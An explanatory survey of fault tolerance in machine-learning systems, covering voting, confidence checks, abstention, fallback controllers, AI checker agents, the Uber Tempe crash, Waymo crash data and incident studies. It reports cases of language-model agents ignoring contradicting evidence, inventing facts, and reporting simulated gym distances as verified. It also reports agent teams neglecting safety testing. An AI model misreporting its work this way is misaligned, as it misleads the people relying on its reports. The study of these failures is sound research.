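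They divided the task into single moves. Each call to the model supplied the current position, the previous move and a written strategy for the puzzle, and asked only for the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these tended to contain mistakes. It repeated the call for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

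Let p be the chance that a single answer is right, and suppose, as the worst case, that all the wrong answers agree with one another. If the answers are independent, the right one is first to gain a lead of k votes with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For a model that gets one move in 500 wrong, the table shows what each required lead would achieve over the whole puzzle.

| Lead required | Expected wrong moves in 1,048,575 | Chance of a faultless run |
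|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | about 2,100 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | about 4 | 1.5% |
| 3 votes | about 0.008 | 99% |

The first three answers usually agree, so voting takes about three times as many calls. A small model, GPT-4.1-mini, was enough. Without voting, a model would need an error rate of about one in 100 million moves to reach the same result.

Voting worked in the puzzle even though all the answers came from one model, whereas Li and Hai found almost no benefit from asking one model repeatedly. The results differ because the model made only occasional errors in the puzzle, while models in the screening tasks usually repeated the same wrong judgement. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ, the probability of a wrong answer, was far below one half on every move of the puzzle. If the model had been wrong more than half the time on even one position, the run would probably have failed,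 however many votes the system collected.

Much of the success came from the design of the task. Each call received a correct position and no long record of earlier moves, which avoided the effect that Sinha and colleagues observed, in which a model's past mistakes lead to more. Someone also had to supply a strategy that reduces the puzzle to simple steps, each with exactly one right answer, so that the system could compare answers character by character. An agent repairing an unfamiliar program has no such strategy, and two good repairs may have no lines in common.

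## Experiments on checking outputs, declining to answer and falling back

Voting requires several answers that a program can compare. A car with only one sign classifier can instead check whether each answer looks trustworthy and do something else when it does not. This is fault tolerance by detection and recovery. Its value depends on how many wrong answers the checks catch and reject, and on what happens in the rejected cases.

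### The steps from input to fallback

An input check examines each camera picture before the classifier does. Simple checks look for a black frame, a blurred lens or damaged data. Harder ones try to detect unfamiliar inputs, meaning pictures unlike anything in the training data. One method uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures and rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar kinds of picture well, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt picture suggests an unfamiliar input.

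The classifier then gives a probability for each type of sign. If the highest probability is below a confidence threshold, say 80%, the system rejects the answer. An output limit rejects answers that are impossible or forbidden, such as a steering angle that the wheels cannot reach. Output limits take little computation and are dependable, but they let plausible mistakes through. If the classifier mistakes a "30" sign for a "50", the output limit accepts the answer because both are real signs. Khokhar and colleagues also describe a timer that rejects answers that arrive unusually early or late.

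In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) list four ways to handle a rejected case: the system can give no output, pass the case to another model, pass it to a human expert, or give the answer along with its uncertainty. The choice depends on the setting. Khokhar and colleagues point out that a car can reject some pictures of a sign if it reads the sign correctly early enough to brake. Railway systems already treat a component that sends no output for several cycles as broken, and they can stop the train. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it needs a way to keep flying without the rejected answer.

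### What a check gains and costs

Suppose a classifier is wrong 2% of the time, and a check catches 90% of its wrong answers but also rejects 5% of its right ones. For 10,000 pictures, the result is:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 9,310 | 490 | 9,800 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 9,330 | 670 | 10,000 |

The system now lets through a wrong answer for only 0.2% of the pictures, but it rejects the answers for 6.7% of them. Nearly three quarters of the rejected answers were right.

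Halving the classifier's error rate would leave 100 wrong answers and no rejections. The check leaves only 20, but whoever or whatever handles the 670 rejected cases will make mistakes too. If the fallback gets a share h of them wrong, the total error rate is

0.2% + 6.7% × h.

The classifier was wrong on 27% of the rejected cases, so the fallback is useful only if it is wrong on fewer. To beat a classifier with half the error rate, the fallback must be wrong on less than 12%. A person might easily manage this with a second, closer picture of the sign, but not with the same unclear image the classifier received.

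Prevention alone could also bring wrong answers down to 0.2%. If error falls as a power of the amount of data with an exponent of 0.35 and no floor, this would take about 720 times as many training examples. Developers can also combine prevention with checking. With half the error rate and the same check, 0.1% of pictures would lead to an uncaught wrong answer, but the system would still reject 5.85% of all pictures, because most of the answers it rejects are right. Rejecting many fewer would require a better check.

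### When declining pays

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the theory of declining to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for trading wrong answers against rejections. Let m be the probability that the most likely answer is right, w the cost of a wrong answer and d the cost of declining. A right answer costs nothing. Answering then costs (1 − m)w on average, so it is better to decline when

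m < 1 − d/w.

If misreading a sign is 50 times as bad as rejecting the picture, the classifier should answer only when it has at least a 98% chance of being right. If misreading is only twice as bad, the threshold is 50%.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores language models in a similar way. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and declining earns nothing. The expected score for answering is m(1 − τ) − (1 − m)τ = m − τ, so answering is better than declining only if m is greater than τ. Under this scoring, the check in the example removes 180 wrong answers but also 490 right ones. It raises the total score only if τ is above 73%, meaning a wrong answer does at least 2.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Recognizing stop signs easily meets this condition, but recommending films probably does not.

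Chow's rule assumes that m is known, but a model supplies only an estimate, which may be far too high. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) therefore sets the threshold using questions with known answers. For each possible threshold, the method counts the errors among the accepted answers and calculates an upper confidence limit for their error rate. It then picks the most permissive threshold whose limit is below the target. The guarantee holds with high probability, but only for questions like those used to set the threshold. The trial-count formula still applies, so showing with 95% confidence that at most 0.2% of accepted answers are wrong takes about 1,500 accepted answers without an error.

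### Classifiers that can reject an input

In their first experiments, published in 2024, Khokhar and colleagues used three datasets: network traffic with attacks, readings from metro trains with air and oil leaks, and records of software errors. The classifiers had to separate normal records from abnormal ones. To simulate surprises, the researchers removed some kinds of attack or failure from the training data but kept them in the test data. For the metro trains, they removed the oil leaks, and unfamiliar records made up 12% of the test data.

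The table shows the metro results for XGBoost, a widely used classifier built from many decision trees.

| Check | Wrong answers let through | Answers rejected | Share of rejected answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.57% | 0% | – |
| Confidence below 80% | 12.57% | 0.01% | 17% |
| Confidence threshold set to reject roughly 15% | 11.43% | 12.79% | 9% |
| Input check | 0.13% | 12.51% | 99% |

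The last two checks rejected almost the same number of answers, but the confidence threshold caught 9% of the errors and the input check caught 99%. This is probably because XGBoost's training data contained no oil leaks and the model labelled them normal with high confidence. A confidence threshold cannot catch such errors, and raising it mainly rejects correct answers.

Khokhar and colleagues confirmed this in further experiments in 2025, which measured how many unfamiliar inputs each design rejected when the main classifier was a random forest. The 80% threshold rejected none in the network and metro data and 4% in the software data. The input check rejected 83% in the network data, 100% in the metro data and 82% in the software data. However, the input check was a classifier that sorted records into familiar and unfamiliar, and such classifiers normally learn from examples of both, so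 it might do much worse with a kind of failure for which nobody had collected examples.

In the network data, combining an input check with a confidence threshold cut the random forest's wrong answers from 12.3% to 2.5%. But it also rejected 22.3% of all records, and more than half of the rejected answers were right. At that rate, a firm that checked a million records a day would have to handle 223,000 of them some other way.

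Khokhar and colleagues also tried recovery blocks, in which a rejected input goes to a series of other classifiers until one is confident enough to answer. In one version, the last classifier was a decision tree that reported full confidence in every answer. This version never rejected an unfamiliar record in any of the three data sets, so a fallback that always answers can undo the protection of earlier checks.

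The newest benchmark, *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026), tests a monitor that combines several measures of uncertainty. A separate classifier learns from other data sets which patterns in these measures accompany wrong answers. In the best case, a simple classifier was wrong on 22.6% of the records in a network data set. The monitor caught all of these errors and rejected 22.6% of the answers, so nearly every rejection was justified. On photographs of food, the monitor reduced one network's wrong answers from 16.7% to 3.3%, but the improvement was small on flowers and facial expressions.

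The most informative measures compared the classifier's answer with those of other classifiers. For tabular data, the other classifiers included XGBoost, which Khokhar and colleagues chose for its good performance and which is usually much more accurate than the simple classifier in the best case. A developer who can run XGBoost as a checker could also use its answers directly, so part of the apparent success of checking may come from using a better model.

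### Language models that decline

A language model may make fewer false statements only because it answers fewer questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) notes that even withholding answers at random would lower the number of false statements. A fair comparison of two methods has both answer the same share of questions and compares their error rates on the questions they answer. Researchers call this share "coverage", but "answer rate" is clearer because the coverage of a check is unrelated.

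*Safety-Flag* (2026) tested six language models used to moderate content, with each model answering only the half of the cases about which it was most confident. The error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 46.4% to 33.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, whereas answering a random half would have left both rates unchanged. In all six models, confidence helped distinguish correct answers from errors, but someone else would have had to moderate the other half of the cases. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and the newest models may do better.

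Asking a model to check its own answer helps more on some questions than on others. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares self-checking with scores based on the probability that the model gives to the text of its answer. In its experiments, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answering 80% of school science questions, self-checking lowered the error rate from 36.9% to 27.1%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it lowered the rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and another simple probability score did better, at 37.5%. A model that has learned a misconception will probably approve it when asked to check.

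A model can also decline so often that it is hardly useful. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a rule under which models answered only 1% to 6% of trivia questions, though 94% to 100% of those answers were right. On another set of questions, the same rule had an advantage when the researchers corrupted the text that the models were supposed to use. The models then answered only 3.6% to 7.6% of the questions, while a rival method, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, let them answer most of them.

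### A simpler controller that takes over

In machines that move, recovery often means handing control to a simpler controller. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the machine. A second controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to the second controller before it is too late for that controller to keep the machine safe.

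Suppose a learned planner drives a car towards a stop line at 15 metres per second. The simple controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the decision module checks the car's state ten times a second. Braking to a halt takes

15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres,

and the car travels another 1.5 metres between checks. If the car is still going at that speed 24 metres from the line, the module has to hand over. The planner can then be wrong in any way at all, and the car will still stop in time. Engineers need to verify only the brakes, the simple controller, the decision module and the information these use.

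Simplex protects well against bad decisions about a known situation, but a misread sign can cause both controllers to fail.

Gradual changes can also escape notice. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, gives the example of a credit-scoring model at a firm that is moving into a new group of customers. The model still scores every application on time and in the right format, so outage monitoring shows nothing wrong while the model's decisions get worse. Shelby recommends monitoring the mix of inputs and the calibration of outputs, and deciding in advance how much miscalibration counts as a failure. Shelby also warns that a firm may depend on one outside model provider and never have rehearsed working without it. A second model from the same provider would be a poor fallback if the provider had an outage.

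### Proofs that a program can check

Error detection is strongest where a program can check an answer exactly. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, has a checker that tests every step of a proof against a small set of logical rules. The validity of an accepted proof therefore doesn't depend on how often the model that wrote it fails. In 2026, AI models that still made mistakes produced proofs of open problems, and Lean verified them.

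Suppose a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 1,000. If its attempts are independent, 5,000 attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one valid proof, and Lean rejects the invalid ones. The model's accuracy determines how much computation the search takes and whether it succeeds at all. In the formula p × (1 − c) for uncaught errors, c is practically 1, so few errors go uncaught even when p is very high.

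This holds only if the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Lean's conventions can also cause misreadings. For natural numbers, it defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a statement that contains a subtraction may not mean what a mathematician would expect. A person who understands the problem therefore has to read the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof, and check that the proof does not rely on extra assumptions.

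Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, makes the same distinction for software. Formal proofs and other exact tools do not share a language model's blind spots for the kinds of fault they cover, but checks against a specification cannot detect a mistake in the specification itself. Ghanem therefore leaves authority over the specification to people. Nobody has a formal specification for a stop sign behind a branch, so the car has to rely on fallible checks.

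### Agents that check other agents

Developers often use one language model to check the work of another. Ghanem applies the model of Eckhardt and Lee to this case, with one language model as the builder and the other as the checker. Suppose one task in ten is hard. The builder makes a mistake on 55% of hard tasks and 5% of easy ones, and the checker misses 65% of mistakes on hard tasks and 15% on easy ones. Averaged over all tasks, the builder is wrong 10% of the time and the checker's miss rate is 20%. If the two failed independently, mistakes would get through on 2% of tasks, but in this example they get through on 4.25%.

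Ghanem proposes measuring this by comparing how often the checker misses the builder's mistakes with how often it misses mistakes from an independent source. In the example, the rates are 42.5% and 20% respectively. The difference matters when interpreting tests with planted faults. In a 2025 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws in software. This is a good result, but it does not show how many flaws such a system would find in code written by the same model that checks it.

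A team of agents has a further weakness, because each agent can leave the checking to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The test set had 28 cases among 100 patients. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, and everyone else costs $500, so the average is at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. In the teams, one manager divided the work among eight coders.

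The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but at most about 5 for two less capable models. In another task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. A model's safety when working alone therefore did not predict its safety in a team.

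In the sepsis task, agents in teams tested the complete program less often, discovered harm less often and were less likely to try to fix the harm they discovered. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding in psychology that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. This gap shrank to 4 points when the analysis controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. This is a correlation, and it relies on labels from another Claude model, which was told each run's outcome before it labelled the transcripts. In the news task, these behaviours explained much less of the gap.

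Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. The study covers only Claude models, and it uses a single agent's balance between safety and cost as the standard, which may not be right for a hospital. Even so, it shows that adding checkers can fail if none of them is responsible for checking the whole system.

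### Better models as checkers

When no exact test is available, most checkers are learned models too, so training better models can improve fault tolerance as well as prevention. In the *Safety-Flag* results, the most accurate model cut its error rate by two thirds when it answered only the cases it was most confident about, while the least accurate cut its rate by less than a third. Self-checking shows a similar pattern. On the science questions, the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters could answer 46% of questions while keeping wrong answers to at most 10% of those it gave. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* reports only about 10% of questions answered under the same limit for a version with 1.5 billion parameters. If a better model halves both the share of answers that are wrong and the share of wrong answers that the check misses, uncaught errors fall to a quarter of their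 previous level.

In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, more accurate agents were not always better at recognising their own failures. Good models' mistakes also overlap, which weakens voting and makes the models worse at checking one another.

A more accurate model can even leave the number of uncaught errors unchanged. In the example with 10,000 pictures, the check caught 180 of 200 wrong answers. Suppose a new classifier avoids 100 of those mistakes, all of which the check used to catch. The check now catches 80 of the remaining 100, and the same 20 wrong answers get through. Developers who upgrade a model therefore have to test the check again on the new model's mistakes.

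## Evidence from systems in use: accidents, incident records, failed runs and interviews

Experimenters choose which faults to introduce and keep everything else working. In use, several safeguards may be missing at once, for reasons no experimenter would include. Records from use can reveal such combinations, but the way cases are selected limits the conclusions they support. For example, investigators study fatal crashes, and maintainers write up the incidents they could explain.

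### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system, which was still in development. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the system's log to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

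| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
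| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; no braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm and a plan to slow gently |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the system never labelled her as one. Each time the label changed, the system discarded her past positions and treated her as either stationary or travelling along the lane like a vehicle. A few seconds of those positions would have shown that she was walking towards the car's path. The system was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people who did.

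The system was designed to delay its response to some emergencies. If it detected that avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, it waited one second in case the alarm was false, without alerting the operator. It then braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the pause began. Full braking on that road could have stopped the car in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted instantly, but braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have taken about 27 metres.

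Other safeguards were missing. Uber disabled the Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car. The remaining operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the driving time looking down, and looked up about a second before the impact. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

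Better recognition would probably have prevented this crash. Uber simulated it with software from September 2018, which identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. Besides recognising pedestrians better, the new software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, which is a form of fault tolerance because it limits the damage from a wrong label. The simulation therefore does not isolate the effect of accuracy.

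There is better evidence that fault tolerance alone would have been enough. Neither Volvo's standard emergency braking nor an attentive operator would have depended on Uber's classifier labelling the pedestrian correctly. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the crossing on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

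Accuracy still affected the safeguards. Uber added the one-second pause because it feared false alarms, so a more accurate system would have given its engineers less reason to weaken emergency braking. Higher accuracy can also make a human fallback less effective. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash, and the NTSB cites research in which people were worse at noticing automation failures when failures were rare.

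The NTSB investigated this case because someone died, so the case does not establish how often wrong labels led to harm or how often operators corrected them. Uber's other records, which do not count near misses, list 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the fatal crash and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors.

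### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Crash rates show how often a whole system fails. Waymo's cars are the easiest to assess because the company publishes how far they drive. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes per million miles with police records of human driving in the same cities:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers |
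|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, while Waymo's cars had about three. The distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death, but Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and many versions of the software drove Waymo's miles.

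The peer-reviewed figures in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) cover a shorter distance, 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives the main results as 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026), newer peer-reviewed work from Waymo also adjusts the human benchmarks for time of day.

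The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, independently compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used the crash reports that companies must send to the federal road safety regulator. These include scrapes that no human driver would report, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the 736 crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, according to Carrier Management (2026). Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*, almost the same difference as in Waymo's own data.

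The advantage varied by city. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The advantage also varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often.

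These comparisons depend on the companies' descriptions and on judgements about what people would report. Empty cars also complicate them. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that 52% of crashes in driverless operation involved a car with nobody inside. The absence of passengers to injure in these cars accounts for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that hurt someone. The lower injury rate is a real benefit, but it overstates how much better the cars drive.

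Changes in reporting rules can also look like improvements in safety. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents involving automated cars in the United States fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. But in June 2025 the regulator stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents, and the mileage is extrapolated from Waymo's market share.

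Waymo's cars combine trained models with safeguards such as stored maps and a second computer, and their crash rates measure the combined effect. Even perfect crash data would therefore not separate the effect of fault prevention from that of fault tolerance. That would require comparing crash rates with the safeguards on and off, and no responsible company would switch them off on public roads. The rates do show that a system with learned components can be safer than human drivers in a demanding job, at least where Waymo operates.

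Fallbacks can also cause harm. Teoh and colleagues mention a crash in which a driverless car from Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise's recall notice said that the car had mistaken the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over, which is normally a sensible way to recover.

### Failed runs of language-model agents

Researchers can often read the complete record of an agent's run. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs to find where each fault entered and whether anything in the run could have exposed it. In 88 of them, teams of agents were answering questions that required web searches or several steps of reasoning. The other seven came from a mixed collection that included programming tasks. All the runs came from public research collections, and none changed a shared or outside system.

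Half of the faults arose in the first 18% of the run, or by the ninth step of a 50-step run. The failure usually became visible much later. In 42% of the runs, an agent had adequate information but made a wrong decision. In another 26%, an agent invented a fact or result, or used a made-up placeholder. A better model might have avoided many of these faults.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence that contradicted the mistake appeared before the run failed, so the agent had a chance to catch it. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on, so they ignored it in 88% of the runs that contained it. One agent checking the distances to some gyms noted that they were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

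Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, and there was some response in 34, usually a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the wrong information from the system's state. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the information that had caused the problem. Returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the problem was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

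Wang and colleagues recorded no successful corrections largely because of how they chose their cases. They studied only failed runs, and in each they recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the failure. A fault that the agents had fully corrected would not have qualified, and a run in which they corrected every fault would probably have succeeded and been excluded. The agents did repair some errors. In 11 runs, people who had previously labelled the data blamed an earlier step than Wang and colleagues did. Most of those steps were real mistakes that the agents had fixed before a different fault caused the failure.

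The 72% figure also has no comparison with successful runs, which may contain just as much neglected evidence, and contradictions are easier to see once the outcome is known. The language model Claude did all the annotation, and nobody measured how often human annotators would agree with it. Among runs that already had a human label for where the fault entered, Claude's label was within one step of it in 59%, but the two labels were defined slightly differently.

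Wang and colleagues also judged which safeguards could have caught each fault. According to the annotations, an independent checker that read the neglected evidence could have caught the fault in 74% of the runs. They did not rerun the agents with such a checker, so this figure is promising but is not a measured success rate.

A plain text search of one collection gave more solid evidence, showing that 26 of 58 runs crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's labels attributed the failure to an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of them. A more accurate model would not stop the program from printing a made-up answer after a crash. If the program had reported the crash instead, the failure would have been signalled.

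### Incidents in production

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analyses 150 incidents from systems that combine a language model with other parts, such as a search index or outside tools. Of these, 97 came from the public issue trackers and incident reports of 12 open-source projects, and 53 from anonymised reports by a small number of companies. Each incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components, have a documented cause, and either affect users or alert the staff on call.

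In about half of the incidents, the system kept running and passed its routine health checks while its output got worse. People took an average of 4.2 days to notice such failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, a scheduled job began using a new model to turn stored documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The part that processed users' questions still used the old model, so the search compared embeddings from two different models and returned irrelevant documents. The language model wrote fluent answers from these documents for nine days, until a user complained.

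Paul and Nandy attribute 31 of the 150 incidents to the step in which the model generates its answer, and the rest to searching, tools, coordination or the connections between parts. Model errors may cause more than a fifth of failures in production, because the catalogue excludes failures that involve only the model or have no documented cause, and an ordinary wrong answer may fit either description. Fault-tolerance measures caused some of the incidents. In one, a system retried a failed request without limit over a weekend and ran up $2,400 in charges.

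The catalogue's best-known figure, a 71% cut in recovery time, comes from an experiment rather than from the 150 incidents. Paul and Nandy built a test system with six components and injected 23 kinds of fault, one for each type of failure in their catalogue. Average recovery took 28.7 minutes with basic monitoring and 8.4 minutes with at least three of their safeguards. They call the basic monitoring a naive baseline, since many companies already retry failed requests after increasing delays. They also designed the safeguards for the kinds of fault they injected. The experiment therefore shows that the safeguards can work, but the improvement in a real company could be much smaller.

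At least one incident in the catalogue cannot have happened exactly as described. Paul and Nandy write that a test for exact equality failed because converting data between two programming languages changed a threshold from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001. In the standard number format of both languages, those two decimals are the same number. The catalogue's stated causes may be less reliable than the label "documented" suggests.

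Paul and Nandy cite an analysis of 705 failures reported by users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models, in which 45.7% originated outside the model, in the environment or infrastructure. These reports may undercount plausible wrong answers, which are harder for users to notice than crashes.

### Silent hardware faults

Some hardware faults change a result without causing a crash or an error message. Engineers at Google reported in 2021 that they had found a few processor cores in every several thousand machines that sometimes calculated incorrectly. The effect on a model depends on what changes. If a network stores a weight of 0.5 as a standard 32-bit number, flipping the last bit changes the weight by about 0.00000006, but flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Error-correcting memory can repair a flipped bit in storage, but it cannot detect that a processor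 added two numbers incorrectly. Better training cannot remove this fault, because even a model with perfect accuracy on working hardware could give wrong answers on such a processor. Engineers can repeat a calculation on a different processor and compare the results, or regularly run calculations with known answers to find defective parts. Both methods take computing time, and occasional tests can miss a fault that appears only with certain inputs.

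### Interviews with software architects

Incident records rarely show which safeguards developers considered and rejected. Myllyaho and colleagues asked five software architects about this in October 2020, in interviews of about two hours each. All five worked for Finnish companies with international operations, and the researchers found them through existing contacts between universities and industry. The architects had 5 to 23 years of relevant experience, in fields such as media, banking and telecommunications.

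The architects described three kinds of problem with models. Models produced plainly wrong outputs for some inputs, received inputs that were incomplete or damaged, and got worse as real-world conditions grew less like their training data. The software around a model could also spoil correct results. On one platform, a programming mistake gave every user the recommendations meant for the previous user. Such problems could go unnoticed until well after launch, when revenue failed to rise.

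All five mentioned monitoring the overall mix of inputs, although Myllyaho and colleagues had not planned to ask about it. Monitoring the mix of outputs can also give a warning. If a lending system that normally approves half of all applications suddenly approves all of them, something has probably gone wrong, even if each decision looks plausible. Neither kind of monitoring stops individual errors.

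The architects preferred fixed limits on outputs to those on inputs. A limit can stop a system from assigning two passengers to the same seat or reporting a negative age. The architects warned against using too many limits, because one based on a wrong assumption may reject good answers. Only one architect had used a check for unfamiliar inputs, and valued it mainly as a way to find new training data. One had used a default output, such as showing the most popular programmes when a recommendation model fails.

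The architects had mixed opinions on redundancy. Four had seen voting in use and were mostly satisfied with it, but many companies cannot afford to develop and run several models. Two preferred a design in which models compete and the system gradually sends more inputs to whichever performs best. This suits recommendations, where clicks soon show whether a model did well, but not medical devices, where comparing models this way would mean trying them on patients. The architects mostly rejected running copies of the same model as a remedy for its mistakes.

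Customers rarely asked for fault tolerance. The architects thought many customers knew too little about machine learning to ask for it, and did not treat machine-learning projects as complete software products with proper requirements. Raising fault tolerance or responsibility early could frighten customers off. Low demand can also be reasonable. One architect said a bad video recommendation merely meant "looking stupid", and such a service may need no protection beyond a default list of popular videos.

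Myllyaho and colleagues stopped after five interviews because the last ones added no important new ideas. But the five people came from one professional network and may have had similar experiences, and the researchers could not check the confidential projects they described. The interviews show which designs experienced people found practical, but not how many failures those designs prevented. They also took place before companies began using language-model agents widely.
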